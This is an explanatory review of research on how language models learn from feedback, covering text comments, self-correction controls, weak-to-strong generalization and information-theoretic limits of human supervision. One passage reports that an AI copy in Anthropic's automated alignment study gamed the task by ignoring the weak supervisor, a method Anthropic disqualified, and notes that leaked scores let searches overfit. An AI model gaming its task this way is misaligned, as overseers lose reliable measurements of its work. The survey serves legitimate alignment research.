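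In 2025 Yuhan Liu and others found that a reward model rated new answers written from scratch above answers revised with users' feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such models' scores reflect changes in style rather than the repairs. In their sample, revisions made with feedback changed content more often, while those made without it changed tone and format relatively more often.

When an inserted fault was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the faulty copy at least 96 per cent of the time. It had trouble when the answers also differed in many other ways. Labelling errors may exaggerate this problem, because the 205 cases are a tenth of the sample and were selected by exactly the kind of difference that a mistaken label would create.

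The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations and found a similar benefit from feedback. But human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic judgements of whether a revision had fixed the problem, so the results from inserted faults are stronger evidence.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains a signal that is missing from a model's parameters and that self-improvement can't supply. The experiment with inserted faults supports a weaker conclusion. Many of those faults can be deduced from mathematics or the rules of a programming language, so a model with more computing time might have found them. Much of the feedback was probably new to the learner only because the learner lacked the computation to derive it.

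### Learning from comments

Comments help a model most if it can later do without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of training on comments. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, wrote the comments. Song also led the 2024 study of the gap between judging and producing.

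In the first method, self-distillation, the model attempts a problem, reads a comment on its attempt and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the second attempt when given only the original problem. The size of the update depends on how much better the second attempt did than the average first attempt. If one of four first attempts succeeds and all four second attempts do, each second attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. If the second attempts were compared only with each other, each would get an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problems where the comments worked best.

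In the second method, feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the comment from the problem and the attempt, so it gets a detailed training signal even if every attempt fails.

The table gives accuracy on a single attempt without comments:

| Task | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts with a comment between | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
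| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

On Knights and Knaves (a logic puzzle about who is lying) and Shortest Path, letting the model read comments during ordinary reward training taught it to use them but didn't improve its first attempts, which it made without comments. On Binary Matrix, this simpler training was enough to improve first attempts. The gains in competition mathematics were much smaller than on the puzzles.

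Song, Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of the comments mattered by replacing them with a sentence that stated only whether the previous answer was correct. The model still got its second attempt, but self-distillation worked less well. This is good evidence that the detail in the comments helped. It's unclear whether the useful part was the diagnosis or pieces of the solution, since a much larger model could have supplied either.

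A model trained to predict comments can also write its own at test time. More rounds of this self-criticism raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, but the gains levelled off after a few, as they did in the earlier self-checking experiments.

Comments can also improve a piece of work without changing the model. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method that keeps a short list of the best candidates so far. An evaluator comments on each one, and a language model writes a new candidate from the list and all the comments. The cycle can repeat up to 1,000 times.

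One application was the search for molecules that bind to a chosen protein. Scores of 5.0 for one molecule and 4.2 for another give little guidance on what to try next. A table of their properties shows that the first molecule is more like a typical drug but binds less strongly. This is because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach to the protein. A chemist, or a model that knows some chemistry, can then try adding one to the first molecule.

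For several proteins, Feedback Descent found molecules better than 99.9 per cent of the compounds in a database of 260,000. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules, needed on average 3.8 times as many runs of the binding simulator. A program can compute most of the properties given in the comments from the molecule's written formula, so the comments mainly save the model computation. The language model's training on chemistry texts may also account for part of the advantage, and the comparison counts simulator runs but not the language model's computation.

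Feedback Descent is less suited to teaching a general skill. In a comparison by Song, Chen and colleagues, it left accuracy on Knights and Knaves at 5.5 per cent, about where it started, although it beat ordinary reward training on a story-writing test. Written comments can help improve a molecule or prompt, but they may not be enough to make a model reason better about new puzzles.

### Controls for a second attempt

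A model that corrects itself after feedback may have succeeded only because it tried again. If it has a 20 per cent chance of solving any problem of a certain kind on each attempt, a fresh attempt will correct, on average, 20 per cent of its failures without any feedback.

Yao compared several kinds of feedback with two controls. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7 and 25, the target is 46, and the model answers 25 + 7 + 3. Localised feedback tells it that its expression comes to 35 but the target is 46. *Shuffled feedback* is the same sort of message taken from a different failed attempt, so it looks like feedback but has the wrong content. *Resampling* lets the model start again without seeing its old answer or any comment. Each method got one further try at the same 800 failures:

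| Second attempt | Successes out of 800 |
|---|---|
| "The answer is incorrect. Try again." | 34 |
| Type of error | 23 |
| Localised feedback | 38 |
| Detailed message with the size of the error | 20 |
| Shuffled feedback | 30 |
| Resampling | 55 |

Localised feedback beat shuffled feedback by only eight successes, which could easily be chance. Resampling did best, both here and in two smaller repeats. Without these controls, the 38 successes after localised feedback might have looked like evidence that the model understood the feedback.

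The feedback may have failed because it gave the model almost nothing it could use. The value of 25 + 7 + 3 follows from the model's own answer, and an error of 11 doesn't show which operation to change. Seeing the old answer may also have made the model stick too closely to it. These results show that accurate feedback can be worse than none, but they come from one very small model and one type of puzzle, so they don't contradict the gains that larger models make from comments.

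### Feedback Friction

By 2025 researchers broadly agreed that language models could correct more of their errors with accurate outside feedback, while several studies cast doubt on whether they could do so alone. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how fully models use the feedback they get.

In their experiment, one model (the solver) attempted a problem. If the answer was wrong, a second model wrote feedback with the correct answer in front of it, along with a full worked solution where one was available and the history of earlier attempts. The solver then tried again, with all its previous answers and comments in view, for up to ten rounds. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback, but left the reasoning and intermediate steps. (In the multiplication tasks it also hid the partial products.)

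The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). GPT-4.1 mini wrote the best feedback. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly, and always levelled off below the target. The target is the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly, allowing for some of that feedback being faulty. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 per cent below the target. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they ended 3 to 8 per cent below it.

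Both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. In a second multiplication task, solvers had to apply the rules of base 16 to ordinary-looking numbers, and none exceeded 20 per cent accuracy after ten rounds. The feedback was also less reliable on this task, but the solvers fell short even of a target adjusted for that.

The quality of the feedback made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 22 with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which still left eight unsolved.

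Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the Claude models still hadn't solved. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of its labels in a sample. On AIME, it attributed every remaining failure to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver didn't incorporate sound feedback. On a broad test of academic subjects and a trivia test, feedback resistance made up 63 to 72 per cent of failures, and faulty feedback made up most of the rest.

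A solver that shows "resistance" may be ignoring a correction it could use, or it may interpret the correction properly but be unable to apply it. Its answers would look much the same in either case. The answer it keeps giving may also be reasonable. In one printed example, Llama 4 Scout kept answering that wheat began the Green Revolution, the twentieth-century spread of high-yield crops, although the feedback implied that this was wrong. Many histories do begin with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat, so the answer key may be wrong.

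The researchers tested several possible causes:

- **Confidence.** Solvers that assigned high probability to their first answers were no less likely to correct them.
- **Familiarity.** On questions about people, places and works, the popularity of the subject on Wikipedia had no consistent relation to improvement.
- **Length of reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were hardly more likely to remain unsolved.
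- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on largely different questions, so a shared set of impossible problems can't explain the pattern.

These results rule out some simple explanations, at least for the models and tasks in each test, but the cause is still unknown. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better. Gemini 3 Flash fixed almost 96 per cent of inserted faults when a message described the repair, though the faults were small.

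### When the learner is the bottleneck

The multiple-choice questions in *Feedback Friction* almost completely separate how well a learner uses feedback from how much information it receives. Each GPQA question has four options, so identifying the right one takes at most 2 bits. A solver can eliminate an option each time it is told "wrong", so after three such messages only the correct one remains. Keeping track of the eliminated options would therefore give 100 per cent accuracy by the fourth attempt, with no knowledge of science. Llama 4 Maverick reached only about 86 per cent after ten rounds of this feedback.

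The supply of information can't explain the other 14 per cent. Jiang and colleagues observed that solvers often returned to the same one or two answers even after feedback that they were wrong. Raising the sampling temperature in each round, to make the solvers' choices more random, hardly helped. Accuracy improved more, though still not to the target, when the solver wrote 25 answers at a raised temperature and a program discarded any that had already failed. The program added no information, because the solver already had the full list of failed answers and could have used it to rule them out.

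Explanations from GPT-4.1 mini raised Maverick's GPQA score to 96.5 per cent. A learner that kept perfect track of rejected answers would gain nothing from the explanations after the third "wrong", because only one of the four options would be left. Most of the gain must therefore come from the explanations making the answer easier to work out.

Uptake therefore limits how much the available information improves a learner's answers. A source can raise uptake by doing more of the work in advance, but how much it needs to do depends on the learner. Given the same instructions for repairing the same faults, Gemini 3 Flash failed on about 4 per cent of them and Qwen3-8B on 19 per cent.

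## A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

In most of the training described so far, the outside source had the right answers or could check them, but a source can also be less accurate than the learner could become. Suppose a supervisor labels 70 per cent of examples correctly, and a model trained on perfect labels would get 90 per cent right. If the model learns to copy the supervisor, it gets 70 per cent right, but in many experiments the model becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

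The standard experiment is from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In it, a small language model stands in for the human supervisors.

### How much of the gap closes

The researchers train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then train a large model on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score is the ceiling. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

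PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student scores 75 per cent, the PGR is 50 per cent. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about 10 million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on answering yes-or-no questions about language, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred (reward modelling).

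| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40% |

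The best method for language trains the student partly on its own current answers. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student's current answer is "no", counted as 0, averaging the two gives a target of 0.35, which favours "no". In chess, training in stages helped, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one.

Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Students did better if they first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which responses people preferred. The figure of 30–40 per cent also depends on stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers found using correct labels. They call this cheating, since a real supervisor wouldn't have those labels.

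### Replications and a search for better methods

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase the gain failed. Mixing in the student's own answers helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit was small enough to be due to chance. Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit from this for models of about this size.

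The effect also appears in tasks that take several steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from a weaker model's records of interactive tasks, including its failures. It outperformed the weaker model on all three tasks, with a reported recovery of up to 39.4 per cent.

The highest PGR so far, 97 per cent, comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent a combined 800 hours searching for better training methods. Two human researchers spent a week tuning four known methods and reached 23 per cent. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. According to The Decoder, the task was to judge which of two chat responses is better, so it resembles the reward modelling that gave such poor results in 2023.

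The 97 per cent result relied on information from correct labels as well as the weak ones. Each time a copy of Claude tried an idea, a server returned its PGR, which depends on the correct labels. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits about those labels, and a long search can use many scores to find a method that happens to suit one dataset. Tests on other datasets are fairer, and in those the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

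### Labels as a pointer

The leading explanation is that the student already has the ability, and the labels identify which of its abilities the trainer wants. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that can write complicated code. It probably also represents internally whether code does what the user asked, so a supervisor doesn't have to teach it that distinction.

Suppose a model can answer any of 16 yes-or-no questions about a film review without error, such as whether the review is positive, whether it is sarcastic or whether it names an actor. The trainer wants the answer to one of these questions, and the model has to identify which one from the supervisor's labels. If all 16 are equally likely, this takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A supervisor whose labels are right 70 per cent of the time, with random errors, provides about 0.119 bits per label, so at the theoretical best the model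 needs about 4 / 0.119 ≈ 34 labels.

A simple method needs more labels. Suppose the trainer picks 120 reviews so that any two of the 16 questions have different answers on 64 of them, and the model chooses the question whose answers match the most labels. A given wrong question can win only if about half the labels are wrong on the 64 reviews where its answers differ from the right question's. On average, 19 of those labels are wrong. The chance of a win is less than 1 in 2,000 for each of the 15 wrong questions, so the total chance is below 1 per cent. When the model chooses the right question, it answers every review correctly, even though its supervisor gets three in ten wrong.

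These labels give the model new information in Shannon's sense, because nothing it has already learned determines which question the trainer means. The correct answers come from the model's earlier training.

Two results fit this account. Burns and colleagues found that for the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training on a full set of correct labels. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most 5 bits, although the prompt also described the task. In Anthropic's study, one copy of Claude found that the student's most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student always give that answer. Anthropic disqualified this method, but it worked because the student could already identify the task without the supervisor's labels.

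Training on weak labels also makes the right answer easier to extract from a model's internal activity. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to that activity. Its average accuracy was 72 per cent on the original model and 78 per cent on a model trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the pointer account for a small two-layer network. The task corresponds to one direction in a space of d dimensions, and earlier training has narrowed the possibilities to a subspace of s dimensions. The number of labels the student needs grows roughly as s^1.5, regardless of d. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, if d is 10,000 and s is 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 labels, while a learner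 without the earlier training needs at least about 10,000. The proof assumes that the student already knows the subspace and that the supervisor is a fairly accurate specialist, so it shows that labels can work as a pointer, but not that they do so in large language models.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

A student model that outperforms its supervisor must disagree with it on some inputs. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, the student's gain over the supervisor is at least as large as the disagreement between them.

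Suppose two film reviews say the same thing in different words, and both deserve a score of 6. The supervisor gives them 9 and 5, so its average squared error is (3² + (−1)²)/2 = 5. The student recognises that the reviews mean the same and can only give them equal scores. The closest it can get to the supervisor's scores is 7 for both. Its average squared distance from those scores, called the *misfit*, is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The student's average squared error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1, which is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

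The general result is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Here, errors are average squared differences. The correct function must be among those the student can learn, and the student must find the learnable function that best fits the supervisor's labels. The set of learnable functions must also be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex if training changes only the last layer of a network and that layer is linear.

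The proof is geometric. The correct function lies in the convex set, and the student's function is the point in that set closest to the supervisor's function, which may lie outside it. The lines from the student's function to the other two functions meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the supervisor's function and the correct one is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's function to each of them. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the loss function that classifiers normally use.

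Charikar and colleagues tested the rule by predicting properties of molecules, and the gain roughly equalled the misfit. They also used the rule to choose among eight students trained on different supervisors' labels. Under the rule, a student's error should be no higher than its supervisor's error minus the misfit. On one dataset, the student with the lowest limit (0.90) also had the lowest true error. That error was 1.07, above the limit, because real models meet the rule's conditions only approximately.

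The misfit between the two models doesn't show which is better. When the researchers had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy rather than a gain. The same happened when both models' earlier training used very little data, because the simpler model then learned more useful features than the complex one.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies which of a supervisor's mistakes a student will correct. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and gain nothing. But if the student tends to give paraphrases the same label, and many wrongly labelled reviews have correctly labelled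 paraphrases, it can't copy the rule's mistakes without also getting some correctly labelled reviews wrong.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model and estimated how strongly paraphrases linked the rightly and wrongly labelled reviews. The link was stronger for negative reviews (0.85) than for positive ones (0.50). These are the error rates, with the student's taken from the worst of five runs:

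| Reviews | Rule | Student | Student, where the rule gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes where the link was strong but, on balance, none where it was weak. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule couldn't label. These results support the theory, but they come from only one dataset with two classes.

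### When the student learns the mistakes

In the example of the two paraphrased reviews, the student removed the part of the supervisor's error that differed between them. If the supervisor had given both reviews a 9, the student would have copied the 9s, so it would have had no misfit with the labels and no gain over the supervisor.

The pattern of the supervisor's errors can matter more than their number. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistake. The student far outperformed its labels when the mistakes were random, but gained little when they followed from features it could also see. In the most extreme test, the researchers added to every question a sentence revealing the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and from about 80 per cent to 5 per cent with the method that mixes in the student's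 own answers.

EleutherAI compares the student's earlier training to a Bayesian prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the truth starts with a higher probability. Suppose we add a seventeenth question, "what would the supervisor answer?", to the example with 16 questions, and the model could predict the supervisor's labels 75 per cent of the time by imitating it and 70 per cent by answering the intended question. Each label would then provide an average of 0.07 bits of evidence for imitation over the intended question. If the intended question started out a million times more probable, a difference of 20 bits, imitation would become the more probable of the two after about 285 labels. If the model could imitate the supervisor perfectly, this would take only 23 labels, fewer than the 34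 needed to identify the intended question among the original 16.

Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Burns and colleagues observed a similar pattern. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every label once. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives theoretical reasons not to train for too long on weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its statistical model, that a student trained on weak labels need not converge on the truth, however many labels it gets.

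Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is probably because a small model's mistakes don't correspond to anything a large model can easily represent.

Errors can also come from coincidences in the supervisor's training data. If most of its photographs of cows show grass, the supervisor may partly learn to recognise grass. Liu et al. (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, prove that in their mathematical model the student still improves on the supervisor if it has enough labels and exceptions, such as cows on a beach, are as common in its data as in the supervisor's. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped in these cases.

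### Abilities the student lacks

A weak supervisor's labels can't bring out an ability the student doesn't have. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, saved at successive stages of training on text. Each version learned from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor to judge which responses were more helpful or harmless.

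The first 15 or so versions of one model did not surpass the supervisor. Later versions did, and the improvement then levelled off. The supervisor stayed the same, so the change must have come from the model's training on text.

The student's success also correlated closely with the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tested each student through a linear layer on top of a fixed model, so the student differed from the probe mainly in the quality of its labels.

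Even correct labels may not add a missing skill. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with the right answers and then tested them on hard ones. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before this training, and sometimes did slightly worse. The easy puzzles showed the models which task to do, but not how to solve harder ones.

This may help explain the poor results in reward modelling. The student may not already have a clear representation of people's preferences between chatbot responses, in which case it has to learn them from the labels, errors included. Students did better when they were first trained on the conversations, which fits this explanation. But people or stronger models wrote some of the responses in those conversations, which may have given the students extra information. Burns and colleagues leave the cause open.

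### Small models as stand-ins for people

These experiments may overstate how well people could supervise more capable systems. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may imitate human mistakes much more easily than today's student models imitate a small model's mistakes. The test that revealed the supervisor's answer in every question shows how bad the results could be.

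The researchers' second concern is that the students had probably read human answers to similar questions during their training on text. A system that knows more than any person would have learned some things in other ways, and labels might not bring that knowledge out as easily. To test this, they used image models trained only on unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an older image classifier, was right 56.6 per cent of the time. Two students reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent, recovering 58 and 42 per cent of their gaps. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability the student never saw demonstrated, at least for sorting pictures into categories people know well.

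The experiments also rely on correct labels in ways that real supervisors couldn't. The small supervisors learned from correct labels, and researchers used more correct labels to compare methods. Burns and colleagues limited this problem by developing their methods without their largest model and about half of the language datasets. For questions that no person can answer, there may be no correct labels. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model happens to generalise well, someone still has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

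In other respects, people may be able to supervise better than the small models did. The small models only labelled examples, while a person can ask for a proof, question the system or have two systems argue opposite sides. These methods can improve the labels before training starts, and Burns and colleagues regard them as complementary to their own.

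## Human judgements about what people want

What a particular person wants doesn't follow from any rules. A learner with no evidence about a traveller can't work out whether she prefers aisle seats, however long it computes, so her answer gives it new information in the Shannon sense. A supervisor's labels on chess puzzles, by contrast, can only save the learner computing time, because the best moves follow from the rules of the game.

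Most learners do have some evidence. Suppose the traveller chose the aisle on nine of her last ten flights, so the learner thinks it 90 per cent likely that she wants it again. Asking her then adds at most H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, on average. A language model that has read thousands of complaints about middle seats starts with similar knowledge about travellers in general. That knowledge also came from people, through their writing instead of their feedback.

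Many requests combine a wish with a calculation. If a traveller wants the cheapest route to Lisbon, only she can say so, but timetables and prices determine which route that is. She may also misjudge her own wishes, for example by asking for the cheapest route and then regretting it during a nine-hour wait she hadn't thought about.

### From a want to a message

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. A person wants something (W), forms a judgement about it (J) and gives feedback (F). The learner sees only the feedback and the context (S), such as the question the person was answering. In the traveller's case, W includes a dislike of long waits, J is based only on the price, and F is a click on "cheapest".

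The feedback depends on what people want only through a person's judgement of it. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about what people want than the judgement contains, or more than the person manages to express. If the judgement contains 5 bits about what people want and the feedback can carry 3 bits about the judgement, the learner gets at most 3 bits. Let C be this limit.

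Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to derive a minimum error probability from the limit. Suppose a client wants one of M equally likely kitchen layouts, and nothing in the context indicates which. The designer's uncertainty is log₂ M bits before the feedback and at least log₂ M − C bits after it. The designer then picks a layout and is wrong with probability e.

Someone who knew the answer could remove the remaining uncertainty in two steps. Saying whether the designer's choice is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, naming the right layout takes at most log₂ M more. So

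log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + e log₂ M

and therefore

e ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With 1,024 layouts and 3 bits of feedback, the designer is wrong at least 1 − 4/10 = 60 per cent of the time. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take at least 8 bits. The bound is fairly tight here. A client who conveys the exact layout 30 per cent of the time and nothing useful otherwise also supplies 3 bits on average, and the designer is wrong about 70 per cent of the time.

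Cao multiplies this error rate by the smallest loss that a wrong choice can cause, which gives a lower bound on the loss. This requires the possible wants to be distinct enough that no action suits two of them. The bound can be very low. Suppose the learner has to rank ten items in the order a person prefers, and its loss is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Two different rankings may disagree on only one of the 45 pairs, so with 3 bits of feedback the lower bound is only about 1.8 per cent.

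### Whether more feedback lowers the floor

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels can't take a learner below the floor. But more labels can't help because, in the model, each message reflects a new want. The designer gets one message from each client, and since all layouts are equally likely and clients' wants are independent, the designer learns nothing from earlier clients' messages about the kitchen the next client wants.

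If the same client sends three messages about the same kitchen, each can add up to 3 bits. With all 9 bits, the lower bound on the error falls to 1 − 10/10 = 0. Whether the actual error falls depends on where the information was lost. If the client judged correctly but expressed herself badly, further messages can fill in what the first left out. If every message repeats one mistaken judgement, the messages together can't carry more information about what she wants than that judgement does. A version of Cao's conclusion therefore holds for mistakes that people repeat, but not for feedback in general.

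Other evidence also reduces the lower bound. If the designer knows from the client's old kitchen that only 16 of the layouts would suit her, the initial uncertainty is 4 bits instead of 10, and 3 bits of feedback bring the bound to zero.

Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound, using a *PAC-Bayes* theorem, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Let m be the number of training examples, Q a probability distribution over the model's possible settings chosen before seeing the data, and P the distribution after training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

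average loss on new data ≤ average loss in training + √((D(P ‖ Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The divergence here uses natural logarithms, which makes one bit equal to 0.693. Cao shows that its average is at most

mC + m I(W; S) + ρ + D₀

ρ covers whatever the model learns about its particular training data that is unrelated to what people want. D₀ measures how far the typical trained model is from Q. Cao describes the two bounds as ends of one interval because C appears in both.

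The upper end is usually too high to be informative. Dividing mC by 2m leaves C/2, which doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows. For 1 bit of feedback per example, the square root stays above √(0.693/2) = 0.59. For 3 bits, it is above 1, the largest possible loss. In the kitchen example, the interval therefore runs from 60 to 100 per cent error. A real model may learn much less from its data than this limit allows, and the theorem can then give a useful guarantee, but the capacity of human feedback doesn't determine that guarantee.

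The two bounds also apply to the same quantity only if the training score equals the true expected loss given the feedback and context. Calculating that score requires already knowing how people's wants produce their feedback. Cao suggests that once a model has used up the information about people's wants, it will start fitting quirks of the feedback, such as people's liking for flattery. The paper has no experiments, so this is a possible explanation for known problems, not a test of the theory.

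### A claimed floor for every learner that depends on people

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) claims more broadly, in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, that when people are a learner's only source of information about a task and their feedback doesn't fully convey the task, some error remains no matter how large the learner is or how many labels it gets.

The theorem's three main assumptions are that all information about the true target passes through human feedback, that training eventually finds a model that fits this feedback as well as possible, and that every such model is worse at the true task than the best available model by at least some amount γ. The conclusion that the learner ends up at least γ worse than the best available model is little more than a restatement of the third assumption.

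That assumption can fail even when feedback loses most of its information. In the earlier example of film reviews, 30 per cent of the supervisor's labels were wrong at random, yet the model that matched the most labels classified every review correctly. Rodriguez Dominguez lists such noise, biased preferences and the limits of language as the three sources of the floor, but purely random noise does not always produce a floor.

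The paper restates the result in six branches of mathematics. The version for training on human preferences is false as stated. In that version, if people's bias differs between answers, a system that maximises their ratings must do worse than one that maximises true value. Suppose two answers are worth 10 and 0, and people rate them 11 and 0. The bias differs between the answers, but the system still picks the better one.

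The version based on causal inference is more substantive. If two possible truths would lead to exactly the same feedback, no amount of it can show which is the case. For example, raters who can't distinguish sound proofs of a certain kind from subtly flawed ones will mark both alike. If 30 per cent of these proofs are flawed and the learner has no other evidence, it will misjudge at least 30 per cent of them.

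Other evidence can remove this floor. If F is the human feedback, A another signal and T the truth, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(T; F, A) = I(T; F) + I(T; A | F)

The second term is what A adds. For a mathematical proof, a proof checker can supply everything that the raters missed. No program can check what someone wants in the same way, so the extra evidence has to come from the person, such as from her later behaviour. If a traveller clicks "cheapest" and then cancels the flight, the cancellation provides evidence about what she wants beyond what her click provided.

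### What the experiments support

Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small models to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. A mixed method combined each model's score with a measure of how probable another language model found the response. The accuracies were:

| Model | Human labels only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
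| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

Every score is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Reversing all of BERT-tiny's choices would give it 60 per cent, better than any mixture. Scores this far below chance suggest a fault in the training or the data, and moving from 40 to 46 per cent brings a model closer to random guessing.

The test couldn't have revealed the claimed floor, because it measured accuracy against other human choices. A floor caused by human error would appear only if accuracy were measured against a truth that the human labels miss. The models that used only human labels mostly kept improving with more training data. At 8,000 training pairs, all three models did slightly better without the extra signal.

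A test with an artificial reward gave between 49 and 51 per cent for every mixture. On school mathematics problems, accuracy in choosing the correct solution from two rose from 69.6 per cent with human-style scores alone to 98.3 per cent with an equal mixture. But the added signal was whether the final answer matched the answer key. On programming problems, adding a signal that revealed which program worked left accuracy at 48.1 per cent. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the two scores were rescaled before mixing. These results confirm that a learner does better when someone gives it the answers, but they don't establish a floor for learners that rely on people.

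### Demonstrations and comparisons

When many messages come from the same want, their form matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of feedback. In a *demonstration*, the teacher shows the best behaviour. In a *comparison*, the teacher says which of two routes is better. In a *correction*, the teacher improves on a route the learner took. In an *emergency stop*, the teacher halts the learner partway, which implies that standing still is better than going on.

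The learner in this model knows which features matter, such as mud and distance, but not how much weight the teacher gives each. A route's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. If the teacher prefers route A to route B, the learner can discard all weights that would make B better. The volume of the remaining set of possible weights measures how much the learner still doesn't know.

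Larian and colleagues measured this volume in one small grid world with two features. They gave the learner between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback of a single kind, and repeated each test 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every number tested, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only with 15 to 20 pieces of feedback.

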